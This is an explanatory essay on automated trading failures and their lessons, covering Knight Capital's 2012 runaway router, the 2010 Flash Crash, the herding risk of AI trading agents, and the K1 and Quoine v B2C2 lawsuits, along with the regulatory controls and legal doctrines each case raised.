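The simplest control Knight lacked was one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router had already bought 1,000, this control would have blocked the next child order. A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't cover the 212 orders, because they arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

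A capital threshold would also have worked. Before an order goes out, this control adds the order's value to the firm's existing positions and orders still waiting in the market, and rejects the order if the total is too high. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate at which the positions grew, they would have passed that limit in less than a second, but nothing connected the limit to the router.

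Senior employees saw large positions building up in this account when the market opened. Their monitoring program showed trades only after they had happened, sent no alerts, and didn't display the limits, so employees had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, the employees could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

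### What American and European rules require

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, already required controls of this kind and had applied to Knight since July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, that have the wrong price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must control the financial limits itself, even when the orders come from a customer. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

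Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. In its review, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this wording was a drafting error.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices. The error cost it nearly $7.5 million, about what the firm lost every 44 seconds during the August 1 failure. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The August 1 loss led to the SEC's first enforcement of the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013), and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

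The European Union's equivalent is Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on investment firms and markets. Article 17 requires effective controls in general terms, and the details are in a technical standard called RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016). RTS 6 is much more specific than the American rule, and several of its requirements correspond closely to what went wrong at Knight.

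| Failure at Knight | Requirement in RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | A designated person reviews each material change beforehand, and the firm records who made and approved it |
| The router kept repeating filled orders | The system shuts off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee restarts it |
| The position limit could not block orders | The firm automatically blocks orders that threaten its own risk limits |
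| Nobody acted on the emails, and the monitoring program sent no alerts | Alerts go out within five seconds, and employees must respond |
| Employees had no instructions for an emergency | The firm has a kill switch and a policy for using it |

The first of these, a review before the installation, might not have saved Knight, because it could miss a mistake made during the installation. The automatic shutoff very probably would have. Five seconds is fast enough to limit the damage, since at its average rate Knight would have lost about $850,000 in that time.

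RTS 6 requires firms to test algorithms away from the live market. Before deploying an algorithm, they must set limits on the number of stocks, orders, positions and exchanges. Each year a firm must check that its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. Its risk managers must also write a report on its systems and controls, for senior management to approve.

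The kill switch must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. For the switch to be usable, the firm must be able to trace each order to its algorithm and its trader or client. Canceling orders does not stop a program from sending new ones, so the firm must also be able to shut the program down. Neither step reverses completed trades. If Knight had used a kill switch after ten minutes, it would still have had to close roughly $1.5 billion in positions. All these controls work inside one firm, unlike circuit breakers, which pause trading across a market.

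The basic duties have changed little since, though regulators have added detail. The current text of Article 17, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, also requires recovery plans under the EU's digital resilience regulation, which has applied since January 2025. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which traders can override after a warning, from hard blocks, which they cannot override on their own. ESMA also expects firms to prevent loops by comparing the running total of child orders with the parent order, the control that Knight's router lacked.

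Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that most of the trading firms it reviewed understood RTS 6 well but that their compliance varied significantly, according to *FCA*, a summary of the review by the law firm CMS.

In June 2026, the US SEC proposed abolishing a separate rule that protects the best displayed prices on other exchanges. The Market Access Rule, which refers to that rule, would get only conforming amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

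### Readable code and AI

SMARS was ordinary code that Knight's programmers could read, and the SEC found that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the fault. Readable code made it possible to establish afterwards exactly what had happened, but it helped little during the 45 minutes, when SMARS was making about 1,500 trades a second and the people who understood it best made things worse. Owners therefore still need automatic limits on a system even when they can read its code.

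The case involved no AI, so it is not evidence that learned models are more likely to fail. It does suggest that controls such as a capital threshold would work equally well on those models, because a threshold only adds up the value of orders, whether a simple router or a neural network sends them.

Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones is harder when an AI agent decides for itself how much to buy. Knight's router had a customer's order to check against, so buying the 1,001st share of a 1,000-share order would plainly be a mistake. The agent has no such order, so its owner has to rely on limits on total positions, losses and the number of orders. Those limits would stop a runaway loop but not a series of bad trades of normal size.

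ESMA's briefing recommends that firms consider retesting a system after retraining its model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. It also says that trading algorithms should be explainable, because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how they work. That is reasonable for a router like SMARS, but ESMA does not explain how a firm could meet this requirement with a language model whose stated reasons may be false.

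### Who paid

Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. The firm's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Customers and trading partners also lost confidence, and Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that the resulting cash shortage would have threatened its survival without immediate help. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reported that trading on Knight Match, one of the firm's systems, fell 44% from July to August.

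Six financial firms rescued Knight on August 6 with $400 million, in exchange for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each. A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle* puts their stake at about 73%, which left the old shareholders with roughly 27% of a much weaker company. The rescuers took a risk, but they didn't bear the original loss. The Times Colonist's *Knight given lifeline after stock glitch* reports that one of them, the rival trading firm Getco, temporarily took over Knight's duties in 524 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. Getco merged with Knight in 2013.

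The effect on employees is less clear. After the rescue, chief executive Tom Joyce said it was too early to tell whether the firm would shrink (Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*).

Much of the money Knight lost went to whoever was on the other side of its trades. Other investors who traded the same stocks that morning did so at prices that Knight's orders had distorted. Some lost money as a result, while others got better prices than they otherwise would have. The $12 million penalty came more than a year later, after the merger, so it fell largely on people who had not owned Knight when the router failed.

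## The 2010 Flash Crash and the risk of machines reacting alike

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Many trading programs reacted to one another and together produced a fall that none of their owners wanted. One faulty program caused Knight's loss, but the official account of the 2010 crash mentions no faulty trading program.

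Staff of two market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon of the crash in a joint report in September 2010. It is the second of three documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the joint report and adds a study of trading records from May 6 and the three days before.

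### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall without selling their shares. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If the market had traded 10,000 contracts in the last minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If trading tripled, its sales target would triple too. A human trader would probably have slowed down when the price started to drop sharply, but the program had no instruction to do so.

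High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments and hold very little, bought many of the first contracts, as did investors who wanted to keep them. Arbitrageurs also bought the cheaper E-mini and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. These arbitrage trades spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders soon tried to unload their contracts and began selling them to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised volume, and the Waddell & Reed program tied its sales to volume. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts.

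Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing. At 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told the SEC in a letter that the price then fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. It said the last 6 points of the fall took five thousandths of a second, as the falling price set off stop orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level.

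The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place until an auction set a new opening price. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise.

The pause did not cover shares, and many of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Shares could trade at a cent because trading firms had left placeholder offers in the market that they never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were close to their earlier prices.

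Many of the people who sold at absurd prices were small investors with stop orders. The exchanges later canceled trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price, but an investor who had sold a share for half its value received no compensation.

### Whether one order could cause the crash

CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on a single order. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The seller executed more than half of the order while the price was rising. This fits the joint report, in which about 40,000 contracts remained to be sold at 2:45, when the price began to recover.

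The square-root law of market impact supports part of this objection. With a daily volatility of 2% and the constant measured in Tokyo, an order for 1.3% of the day's volume should move the price by about 0.2%. The E-mini fell nearly 5% in those three and a half minutes, so something else must have been wrong with the market.

But the exchange's percentages understate how hard the order was to absorb, because the volume included the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of high-frequency traders and market makers did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. The order was more than 12 times that size. Longer-term investors had to buy the rest, but events in Europe had already unsettled the market that afternoon, and too few of them were willing to buy within minutes.

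The same study found little evidence that high-frequency programs changed how they traded during the crash. The statistical relationship between their trading and price changes was the same as on the three previous days. They tended to buy just as prices rose and sell just as prices fell. Market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash. A program can therefore be harmless for days and then contribute to a crash without changing its behavior, which makes the danger hard for a supervisor to spot by watching that program alone.

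Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the E-mini and shares broke down. While arbitrageurs are active, someone selling E-minis can in effect reach buyers in the stock market too. Without them, the seller depends on the few buyers in the E-mini market and has to accept a much lower price.

In 2015 American prosecutors and the CFTC brought charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. Sarao practiced spoofing, placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the CFTC (2015), he had modified an off-the-shelf trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once and keep them at least three or four price levels away from the best offer. Other traders could see these orders but were unlikely to trade against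 them. On May 6, 2010, the program ran for more than two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million of these orders.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted in a settlement that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including May 6 (CFTC, 2016). The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* puts his illegal gains at $12.8 million or more. In January 2020, after he had spent four months in jail and helped prosecutors with other cases, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)).

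The guilty plea does not establish how much the spoofing contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a third paper with that title, examined every order at the ten best prices on each side of the market. It found that an imbalance of orders far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices, and concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. It could not rule out that some programs reacted to distant orders, because the programs' designs are secret. Another reason for doubt is that Sarao used his spoofing program on more than 400 days, according to the CFTC's complaint, and only one of them had a flash crash.

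Together, the studies favor the joint report's explanation that the crash was caused by a large sell order executed without regard to price in a market with few willing buyers. Heavy electronic traffic alone was not enough to cause a crash. Aldrich and colleagues note that the exchange received even more messages on August 9, 2011, also a tense day, and the E-mini did not collapse.

### What a trading pause can stop

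The fall fed on itself because several conditions held at once. A pause in trading removes some of them.

| Condition | Effect of a pause |
|---|---|
| A program keeps selling at any price | None. It can resume afterwards, as the Waddell & Reed program did |
| Fast traders can hold only small positions | None. Their limits stay the same |
| Fast traders resell to one another, and the higher volume speeds up the selling program | Stops during the pause, since there are no trades |
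| Falling prices trigger stop orders, which push prices down further | Stops during the pause, since the price cannot fall |
| Buyers withdraw | They have time to return, but may choose not to |
| Arbitrageurs carry the fall into other markets | Stops only if the other markets pause too |

The timing suggests that the five-second pause worked. CME Group testified that the E-mini and shares fell almost in tandem until the pause, and that the E-mini then stopped falling while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The exchange had an interest in praising its own software, but the prices support its account.

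Aldrich and colleagues raise another possibility, that traders returned because they could tell which prices were out of date. Reports of SPY trades arrived later and later during the crash, so programs may have been working with old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labeling the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. They call this idea preliminary, and both explanations could be true, since a pause also gives data time to catch up.

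### Circuit breakers since the crash

Regulators introduced pauses for single stocks in June 2010. On May 31, 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. It blocks trades outside a band around a stock's recent price. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the bands as 5% for stocks in the main indexes and 10% for most others, both doubled at the start and end of the day. If traders still want to trade outside the band, trading in the stock can pause for five minutes. With a 5% band around $39.98, nobody could have sold Accenture below about $38.

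The SEC also approved tighter circuit breakers for the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day, according to a summary on JD Supra. The older rules used the Dow Jones index and had halts of 30, 60 or 120 minutes, according to Compliance Week. They did not stop trading on May 6. The new 7% threshold would have stopped it, because the main indexes fell 9 to 10% below their opening level. But the market was already down about 4% when the steepest part of the fall began, so the halt would have come roughly halfway through that part.

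The new breakers halted the market four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that just after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. However, trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

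### When many traders use the same model

In 2010 the trading programs came from different firms and followed different rules. Today thousands of people can hand their trading to agents that run on the same few language models. If those agents misjudge the same piece of news in the same way, their mistakes add up instead of canceling out.

Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell $1,000 of a stock, and each is equally likely to do either. If they decide independently, the typical difference between total buying and total selling is about $32,000. With a correlation of ρ between any two agents' decisions, it is

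$1,000 × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the figure to about $318,000. The gap also widens as more people join. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 agents doubles the imbalance if they are independent but almost quadruples it if they are correlated.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build a theory around the same effect. Their measure of risk is

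r = φρβ ÷ λ′

where φ is the share of traders who use AI, ρ is the correlation of their signals, β is the strength with which forecasts change the prices they are meant to predict, and λ′ is the effective price impact. Doubling the correlation doubles the risk if nothing else changes. The formula shows what to measure, but it cannot tell anyone how large ρ is in a real market.

Controls on individual accounts would not catch this kind of problem. If 10,000 customers' agents each sell $5,000 of shares, each order is within its account's limits, but the total is $50 million. That is almost as much as the sales that pushed the E-mini down more than 1% in half a second, when hardly any buyers were left.

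### Experiments on herding

Herding means many traders taking the same side at the same time. In laboratory studies, researchers often use the word more narrowly, to mean ignoring one's own information to follow other people. Language models may herd less than humans in this sense. Ren and colleagues report that in Federal Reserve experiments, language-model agents relied mostly on their own information and herded less than human subjects.

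*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested models in a type of laboratory market where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. Some markets contained copies of one model and others a mix of models. Prices usually settled near the asset's fundamental value, which is the value of its future payments. GPT-3.5 pushed prices too high without a clear crash, and Mistral and Grok 2 produced modest rises, but these swings were weaker than is common among people. Most models also forecast prices more accurately than human traders did.

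However, the models' final portfolios were more alike than people's. This matters less in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payments and traders can work out what the asset is worth. If they all value it correctly, they will buy when the price is too low, which stops a crash. In a real market nobody knows the correct value, so traders who think alike can all make the same mistake. The models tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the size of the effects may have changed.

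Other experiments produced less reassuring results. In *TwinMarket*, a simulation by Ren and colleagues with up to 1,000 agents, optimism spread until it created bubbles. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, agents with similar prompts traded in similar ways. *Fin-Bias* found that models copy analysts' ratings when their input includes them.

These findings are compatible with the Federal Reserve's. Agents that rely on their own information will act differently only if that information differs. If thousands of agents read the same analyst's report, they can all make the same trade even if they ignore one another. The source of their information may therefore matter as much as the number of models.

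The risk also depends on the type of AI. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money. Some investors used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program learns a score for each possible action. These investors coordinated closely but were prone to runs, in which investors withdraw because they expect others to. Investors that used language models were less prone to runs, but their behavior was more varied and harder to predict.

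The best argument against the fear of a crash driven by identical models is that trading agents vary. People give their agents different goals and prompts, and in *StockAgent*, another simulation in Ren and colleagues' review, changing the underlying model changed how the market behaved. Language models are also inconsistent, which makes it less likely that all the copies of one model will sell at once.

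Random variation among AI agents does not remove a tendency they share. If a news report gives each of 10,000 agents a 70% chance of selling and a 30% chance of buying, about 7,000 will sell and 3,000 will buy. Giving the agents different prompts helps only if it leads them to judge the news differently.

If AI traders are more rational than people, they could even make crashes rarer. Anyone who bought Accenture at $30 during the Flash Crash would have gained almost a third within minutes. A program that recognized the bargain and had money available would have supplied the missing demand. To do this safely, it would have had to tell a temporary collapse from a fall caused by real bad news, which was difficult in 2010 because of the worries about Europe.

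### Official warnings and missing data

In an earlier article, which interest.co.nz reprinted, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) credited automated trading with making large American markets faster and better at absorbing big trades, but also linked it to flash crashes. In *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, Tobias Adrian describes AI as increasingly embedded in financial decision-making and asks supervisors to strengthen their oversight of it. In July 2026, when he was about to leave a senior post at the IMF, Adrian published a paper warning that AI could cause herding and flash crashes, according to the German news report *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026), which connects the danger with concentration.

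The Bank of England has raised similar concerns, and a panel at the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) discussed whether shared models could create new forms of herding. These concerns are reasonable, but the experiments do not yet show that AI agents herd more than the people they replace.

Evidence of herding from live markets is scarce, although many agents in one large deployment bought the same token. Ren and colleagues mention a standard way to measure herding, the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure. It compares the share of traders buying a particular stock with the average share across all stocks, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. None of the studies in their review had applied it to live trading by AI agents.

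Without such measurements, it would be difficult to show that AI agents caused any particular market fall in 2026. Kirilenko and colleagues could study the Flash Crash in detail because the exchange had given the CFTC a record of every trade, including the accounts on both sides. To investigate a crash among AI agents, a regulator would also need to know which accounts the agents controlled, which models they used and what information they had received. Account numbers alone would not show that a thousand sellers had relied on the same model.

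## Two lawsuits over trades that no person decided

Courts often decide who has to pay for a loss by asking what somebody said, knew or intended, and those questions are hard to apply when a program chose the trade. Two lawsuits over trades in 2017 and 2018 raised this problem. In London, an investor blamed the firm that had sold it an AI trading system. In Singapore, a cryptocurrency exchange canceled trades in which one program had charged others about 250 times the market price.

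### The K1 system

In March 2017, the Hong Kong investor Li Kin-kan had lunch in Dubai with Raffaele Costa, whose firm Tyndaris was preparing a fund run entirely by AI. Its system, K1, would scan news and social media, estimate investors' mood, predict American share prices and send orders to a broker. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) describes these events based on court filings. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) reports that Li's company, VWM, wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias.

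Tyndaris said it had tested K1 extensively on past data and in live trading. Costa sent Li simulations showing double-digit returns, though the two later disagreed about how thorough these backtests were. Li put in $250 million, and leverage from Citigroup raised the amount K1 managed to $2.5 billion.

K1 began trading in December 2017. On the morning of February 14, 2018, it bought $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, predicting that the index would rise. American inflation was then higher than expected, and the index fell. A stop-loss order closed the position at a loss of 1.4%, which cost the fund $20.5 million, or about 8% of Li's cash. The index recovered within hours. VWM, which had by then lost about $22 million in total, told Tyndaris to stop trading.

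Tyndaris sued first, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, arguing that false statements about K1 had persuaded it to invest. In English law, a false statement that persuades someone to enter a contract is a misrepresentation.

| Subject | What VWM said Costa had told Li | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-losses | K1 would set the level itself each day, using deep learning | Costa denied this and said he had told Li that people would set it |
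| Timing | K1 would trade at the best moments during the day | Costa had described this as a later ambition. K1 made at most one trade, in the morning |
| Developers | The team included people who had worked on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | K1's developer said none of his advisers had. One had written a Soviet chess program in the 1960s |

Daniel Mattes, whose company 42.cx developed K1, said that K1 was never designed to set stop-losses. He said it only produced signals about investors' mood, and Tyndaris decided how to act on them. Mattes had an interest in shifting responsibility to Tyndaris. But if he was right, a promise that K1 would set its own stop-losses was false, and the remaining question was whether Costa had made that promise.

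### Why the sales pitch mattered more than the forecast

Tyndaris's lawyers said that nobody had guaranteed a profit. Even a system with a real edge loses money on many days, so VWM could not win just by showing that K1's forecast for February 14 was wrong. It had to show what Costa had said about K1, that K1 did not work that way, and that VWM had relied on the statement. A court can decide all three points from emails, design documents and witnesses, even if nobody can explain why K1 predicted that the index would rise.

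The parties also disputed whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager and how much human intervention was appropriate, which are also questions about people's conduct. Simmons & Simmons expected a future defendant to argue that an AI's independent decision breaks the link between the manager's conduct and the loss, but thought this argument unlikely to persuade a court in the short term.

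The rebound VWM cited was weak evidence that the stop-loss was crude. Without a stop-loss, the position would have lost $75 million if the index had kept falling to 5% below the purchase price. The live results also could not show whether K1 had an edge, because it had traded for only about 50 market days and at most once a day, which is far too few trades to separate skill from luck.

*How has AI impacted litigation?* (Collyer Bristow, 2025) notes that the parties settled in May 2020, before the trial, so no court ruled on the dispute. VWM, the investor, bore K1's trading losses as they happened, while Tyndaris risked its fees and a damages claim.

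A later ruling and a later legal statement would help an investor in Li's position. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the difference in fare. That was a small consumer case, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group chaired by the senior judge Geoffrey Vos, takes the same view of English law. It published a legal statement on AI harms on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the Taskforce concluded that a business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it.

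Fraud is harder to prove than carelessness. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce suggests that a person commits deceit through an AI's statements only if they either knew enough about what the AI would say and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true. A fund manager whose chatbot invented a track record might therefore be liable for carelessness but not for deceit.

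On November 24, 2025, the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, ruled that victims of deceit can have a claim without having been consciously aware of the false representation (Quinn Emanuel's *A new dawn for banking misrepresentation claims under English law*). This matters most when a seller implies something without stating it. For example, a seller who presents a successful backtest might imply that they have not hidden twenty failed ones. An investor who never thought about this could still have a claim if the seller was dishonest and the false impression influenced the decision to invest. Privy Council rulings carry great weight in English courts but do not normally bind them.

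### Ten bitcoins for one ether

In the second case, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), those who lost money had traded against the program that profited from them. They had not bought it or relied on it.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker, responsible for about 98% of market-making trades. Its program placed buy and sell orders using prices copied from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Nobody was alerted because someone had switched off the notification. Over the next six days, traders used up the remaining orders.

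The trading firm B2C2 was another market maker on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its program, which calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The program would have stopped working without enough orders, so Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for selling one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins.

Two customers, the firm Pulsar and a trader called Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. To check whether they could repay it, Quoine calculated what it would cost to buy the ether back from the sellers then on its exchange. Buying back 100 ether would cost 4 bitcoins at the market price but 1,000 at B2C2's fallback price. As sellers disappeared, Quoine's software wrongly classified both customers as close to default. It liquidated their positions by buying ether at the best price available late on April 19, which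 was B2C2's.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoins, for 3,092.5 bitcoins. The exchange's software didn't check whether the buyers had enough bitcoins. It spent about 3,000 bitcoins on behalf of one buyer, Pulsar, which had only about 13.5.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine canceled the trades that day and took the bitcoins back. B2C2 sued, because under Quoine's terms a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had also warned, in a separate risk statement, that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The courts held that Quoine had not given customers enough notice of this warning to make it part of the contract.

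### The majority's reasoning

Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake, a doctrine for contracts in which one side makes a mistake and the other side knows it. For example, if a shop accidentally lists a $1,000 printer for $10 and a buyer who notices the error orders a hundred, the shop may not have to deliver them. Four of the five appeal judges rejected this defense.

1. Two programs can make a binding contract even if no person knows about it at the time. People who trade by program have agreed to accept the results, at least within the limits they programmed.
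2. To undo such a contract, the mistaken side must show that the other side knew of the mistake. In Singapore it is also enough that the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably.
3. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input and could not develop its own responses. It had no knowledge of its own and did only what its programmer had set it to do, so the court has to ask what the programmer knew.
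4. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program to the moment of the trade. A person who discovers a fault later and leaves the program running to exploit it counts as knowing.
5. The programmer need not have foreseen the particular mistake. The test is whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of this.
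6. Boonen did not know this. He chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in very unusual markets. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards.

The majority also rejected the ordinary common-law version of the defense for a separate reason, sufficient on its own. Both programs had operated as designed, so the customers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the contracts.

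B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, though it lost a second claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins on trust. The courts left the amount of damages to be decided later. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoins themselves, because their price had risen so much since the trades.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a British judge on the panel, agreed that the mistake was not about a term of the contracts, but he would have let Quoine cancel them under equity, a more flexible body of law. He thought the court should ask whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen's email showed that a reasonable trader would have. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and said that people do not accept their results unconditionally.

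The majority and Mance drew different conclusions from the same email because they focused on different times. The majority took it as evidence that Boonen was surprised by the trades and had not planned to exploit a fault. Mance concluded that Boonen recognized the mistake as soon as he saw the trades, and that keeping the money after that was unconscionable.

Mance objected that the majority's test is almost impossible to pass. A programmer would have to know in advance that a trade at the fallback price could never have an innocent explanation, and it is nearly always possible to imagine one. The majority answered that the traders had chosen a method that gave them no final chance to review the terms, so a court should not add one.

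Mance has the better argument on these facts. A price 250 times too high was almost certainly a mistake, and Quoine reversed the trades within a day. But his rule would be harder to apply to a price that was 30% too high in a falling market. A trader that doesn't know whether a court will cancel a trade also doesn't know whether to resell what it bought. B2C2's program sold nearly a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before the reversal. Mance would have protected innocent third parties, but a market maker that has resold at the normal price can still lose money when a court undoes only its first trade. An exchange can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing a clear cancellation rule into its contracts.

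### When nobody wrote the strategy

The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the open question of whose state of mind counts when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time.

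If B2C2 had used reinforcement learning instead, the program might have learned in training that offers at absurd prices cost almost nothing and occasionally earn a fortune, because other people make mistakes. Nobody would have chosen the price of 10 bitcoins, and the developer might not have known that the program made such offers. If a court considered only what the developer knew, B2C2 would keep the money, but a firm that deliberately programmed the same strategy would lose it. Customers would lose the same amount in both cases, so the rule would reward firms for not understanding their own systems.

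The majority's wording partly limits this problem. The judges counted willful blindness as knowledge, and they considered everything the owner learned before the trade. A firm whose backtest showed that most of the profit came from a few sales at 100 times the market price could hardly claim ignorance. An owner who merely failed to check is in a stronger position, because the other side would also have to prove unconscionable behavior.

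Determinism is also the wrong test. Once its training has finished, a neural network can be fully deterministic, always placing the same order for the same input, even though no person decided what that order should be. A simple program that picks prices with a random number generator is not deterministic, yet its programmer understands it completely. The majority's reasoning depends on whether a person chose the program's responses, and a trained network does not meet that half of the majority's definition.

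A language-model agent complicates matters because its owner may not be a programmer. If a customer tells an agent to "trade crypto and keep the risk low", three parties have shaped the resulting orders: the company that trained the model, the company that built the trading tools, and the customer. The majority referred to the programmer "or the person running the algorithm", which suggests that the customer's knowledge would matter. But this customer knows nothing about any particular order, so they could probably keep a windfall from someone else's mistake. That would probably change if the customer had told the agent to look for people making errors, or had read and approved the sale at 250 times the market price.

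The agent might write, just before selling, that the buyer must have made a mistake. If a program has no knowledge of its own, that sentence doesn't show that anyone knew of the mistake unless a person reads it in time. Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable trader, whatever kind of software made it.

The customer is also at risk when the agent makes the mistake. If it misplaces a decimal point and buys at 250 times the market price, then under the majority's reasoning the customer would be bound by the trade unless someone on the seller's side knew about the mistake. The customer could argue that the order fell outside the limits they had set. A judge could read those limits in the code of B2C2's program, but an instruction like "keep the risk low" is much vaguer. Whether the broker would have to compensate the customer is a separate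 question.

### Deceiving a machine, and suing its developer

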